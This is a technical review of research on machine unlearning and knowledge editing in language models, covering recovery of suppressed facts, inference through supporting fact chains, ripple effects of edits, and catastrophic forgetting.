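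Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, measured how often suppressed answers came back in three open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. After gradient ascent or NPO, 78% to 87% of the answers to direct questions returned at lower precision. With another method, which shifts the model's attention away from key words, 0% returned at lower precision in the largest model, but 91% returned in a different test. So a method that passes one test may fail another. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) likewise describes a model in which further training restored suppressed material but lower precision did not.

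These figures don't all measure stored knowledge, because a model can guess some answers, such as the continent where someone was born. Later training may also teach it to guess better. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) controls for this by giving the same later training to a model that never saw the forgotten facts, but it studies models of knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts), not language models.

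Newer methods show that at least the precision problem can be avoided. Forgetting with *KUDA* (2026) survived storage at 4 and 8 bits per weight, although the 4-bit version lost some general ability. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept word-for-word recall of books at 0.87 on a 100-point scale after 4-bit storage. For news articles, recall rose by 4.7 points, but only to 5.8.

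But removing knowledge more thoroughly usually does more damage to the model's other abilities. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing methods tend to be either reversible or too destructive. In one of Qian and colleagues' comparisons, the method that removed the target knowledge most thoroughly halved the model's score on reasoning tests, while RMU preserved 99% of the score but removed little of the knowledge.

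### Facts that imply the forgotten one

Qian and colleagues also tested forgotten facts indirectly, with six kinds of question that each require a different logical step. The results varied widely. For one method on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 63.5% on questions that chain two facts together, but by 27.6% on questions that reason backwards from something false. In a few cases, accuracy on indirect questions rose after unlearning. These answers therefore did not all depend on one fact that unlearning had removed.

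Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to remove the supporting facts as well. They used the Harry Potter books, in which Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. A model that forgets this can still infer it if it knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both and Molly Weasley the mother of both. The researchers therefore searched a model's knowledge for chains of facts that imply the one to be forgotten. They then chose the set of facts that breaks every chain with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty for removing a fact is higher if the model is more confident of it.

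Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.80 that Arthur is Ginny's father, 0.90 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.70 that Molly is Ginny's. Forgetting both of Ginny's parents prevents the inference that Ron and Ginny are siblings while removing the least total confidence (0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50), but it leaves Ginny with no known parents.

Wang and colleagues tested this on two open models from 2026, with 100 target facts. The results for gradient ascent were as follows. The chain score runs from 0 if the supporting chains are intact to 1 if they are all broken:

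| Model and facts removed | Chains broken | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets and all support | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets and cheapest set | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 31B, targets only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B, targets and all support | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B, targets and cheapest set | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

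Gemma's perfect chain score comes from a model that has collapsed. A chain counts as broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong, so a model that gets everything wrong scores 1. Choosing fewer facts avoided this collapse but left more chains usable.

The scores for removing only the targets are also odd, because most of the chains on Qwen broke even though they don't include the target. Some of the supporting facts may have been among the other 99 targets, since the researchers picked the facts with the most support and family relations imply one another. The rest of the breakage would be collateral damage, which can look like deep forgetting on this score.

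### Ripple effects

Knowledge editing replaces a fact instead of removing it. A well-known method, ROME, treats part of the network as a table that links subjects to facts, and adds one component to a weight matrix so that the subject leads to the new answer. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the benchmark RippleEdits to check what else changes. Its six tests cover:

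- logical consequences, for example that a new brother's sister is the person whose entry changed
- facts about the new answer, such as the country Porto is in
- facts that lead to the subject, such as the author of *The Salt Road*
- other names for the subject
- other correct answers, such as a person's existing siblings after the edit adds one
- unrelated facts about the subject, which should stay the same.

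The results cover only edits that had worked when the model was asked directly, and only questions the model could answer before the edit. Even so, average accuracy for methods that change the weights was only 38% to 66%. Models handled other names for the subject easily but often got the logical consequences of an edit wrong, especially for famous people. After edits with ROME, a 6-billion-weight model got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more connected facts.

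In samples of cases where ROME failed to update related knowledge correctly, the model kept giving the old answer only 21% to 27% of the time. In the other cases, the edit had affected the related knowledge, but in the wrong way, and the model gave a different wrong answer, produced unrelated text or said that the answer was unknown.

The models in that study are very old, but newer editing methods have not solved the problem. *SUIT* (2025) reports these results for 100 edits about popular subjects:

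| Test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Facts about the new answer | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Facts that lead to the subject | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other names for the subject | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | 22% | 60% | 50% |

By these figures, the edited model would give Porto for "Ilse Varga" or "I. M. Varga" but not for "the author of *The Salt Road*". The zeros may partly reflect the setup, since MEMIT scored 21% on that test with GPT-2 in 2023. The results in the last row are also poor, since at least 40% of the answers changed when they should have stayed the same. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) points out that edits can even change facts about unrelated subjects if the model represents them with similar vectors, which superposition can force it to do.

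*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of up to 24% between scores on edited facts and scores on facts that follow from them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the models tested were versions of GPT-2, which often failed on the edited facts too. Some of the rules that determine what follows from an edit, which software extracted from a database, are also only tendencies. In one example, changing an actress's citizenship should change her husband's nationality because spouses usually share one, but a coherent model could reasonably leave his unchanged.

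### Forgetting during training

Leaving text out of the training data avoids many of these problems because the model never stores the unwanted fact. But omission can leave enough related information for the model to infer it. If the data still include the facts that Emil Varga was born in Graz and that Ilse is his twin, a good model should be able to infer her birthplace. Developers also have to know in advance what to leave out.

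A different kind of forgetting can make a model more flexible. In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (2023), Chen and others periodically reset a model's token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, but left the rest of the network in place. The model later adapted more easily to new languages. After each reset, the other layers have to work with newly learned embeddings, so they can't depend too closely on any one set. Training therefore favored separating general processing from particular words, as it did in the small networks that learned variables when any word could play any role. However, the method doesn't target particular facts, and the model relearns the embeddings after each reset.

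Architecture can also make selective deletion easy. The small model in *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) stores facts from its input as a sum of vectors in a separate memory. Subtracting one fact's contribution really removed it, cutting accuracy on that fact from 82.5% to 4.3%, about chance, while accuracy on the other four facts stayed at 84%. But the five facts were unrelated, so the experiment didn't test whether deleting a fact also deletes its consequences.

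### Lost access and lost knowledge

Models also forget when nobody intends it. Fine-tuning on a new task often sharply lowers performance on an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on an old task could fall from nearly 100% to about 10% in 150 training steps, although the model still had the knowledge needed for the task.

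In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two groups of invented biographies and then only on new ones, whose answers resembled those of the second group. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly returned as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. Nothing from the first group had reappeared in training, so the information must have survived the collapse.

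A much smaller network reproduced this pattern. It represents the subject of each fact by a vector with one part that all subjects share and another that is specific to the subject. When all the new answers come from the same part of the vocabulary, their errors push in a similar direction. The vector *h* for an old fact then moves at roughly

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=-\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where *α* is the strength of the shared part and *δ̄* is the average error gradient on the new facts. This speed and direction are the same for every old fact. It is as if someone slid a street map sideways under a fixed grid of coordinates: every corner would be in the wrong place, but the streets would still connect as before.

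The shift later reverses because the network rescales its vectors to a fixed length, so a large common part leaves little room for what is specific to each fact, including the new ones. Training therefore reduces the common part once the model has learned the new facts individually. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts accumulate and cause the lasting decline. In the transformer, subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse, which supports this explanation.

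The pattern depends on the data. When the new answers resembled those of both old groups, recall declined slowly and didn't recover. In a pretrained language model, recall recovered only if the new subjects gave no clue to their answers.

Unlearning may often work similarly, making many facts hard to reach without changing how they relate to one another. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that standard methods mostly change the strongest directions in a model's vectors, and that these changes are easy to reverse. But Palit and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show that a common shift explains failed unlearning.

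### No unified model, or crude tools?

Incoherent forgetting could mean that a language model has no unified model of the facts, only many separate associations. It could also mean that such a model exists and the editing tools fail to change it.

The best evidence that the tools are at fault comes from Cohen and colleagues, who put the new fact in the prompt, in the form "Imagine that ...", instead of editing weights. This beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points on a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model. The same network could therefore work out many of the new fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt, which would be impossible if it had stored only separate answers. The return of suppressed knowledge also suggests that many unlearning methods block access to a fact without removing it.

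However, prompting could succeed even if the model's stored knowledge isn't unified, because the model may combine a stated fact with others as it answers. The weight edits that Cohen and colleagues scored had all changed the direct answer. If a model stored Varga's birthplace in one location and used it for every related question, changing it there should have changed the other answers too. The random-walk taxi network responded this way when researchers edited its position.

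An edit could still change the direct answer without reaching the place where the model stores the fact. But training favors storing facts more than once. Training text may call Varga "the Graz-born novelist" on one page and "an Austrian writer" on another, and learning each phrase separately lowers the loss. Park's network similarly stored new distances outside its shared map.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Current editing tools are crude enough to damage unrelated facts, and models can combine facts better than their performance after editing suggests. But a more precise tool that changed only one stored copy of Varga's birthplace would still leave the description "an Austrian writer" unchanged. The tests also gave models little room to notice the conflict. RippleEdits, for example, limited answers to 20 tokens. A model that reasons at length could recall the new birthplace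 and work out the country from it, but it could also recall that she is Austrian and conclude that the new birthplace must be wrong.
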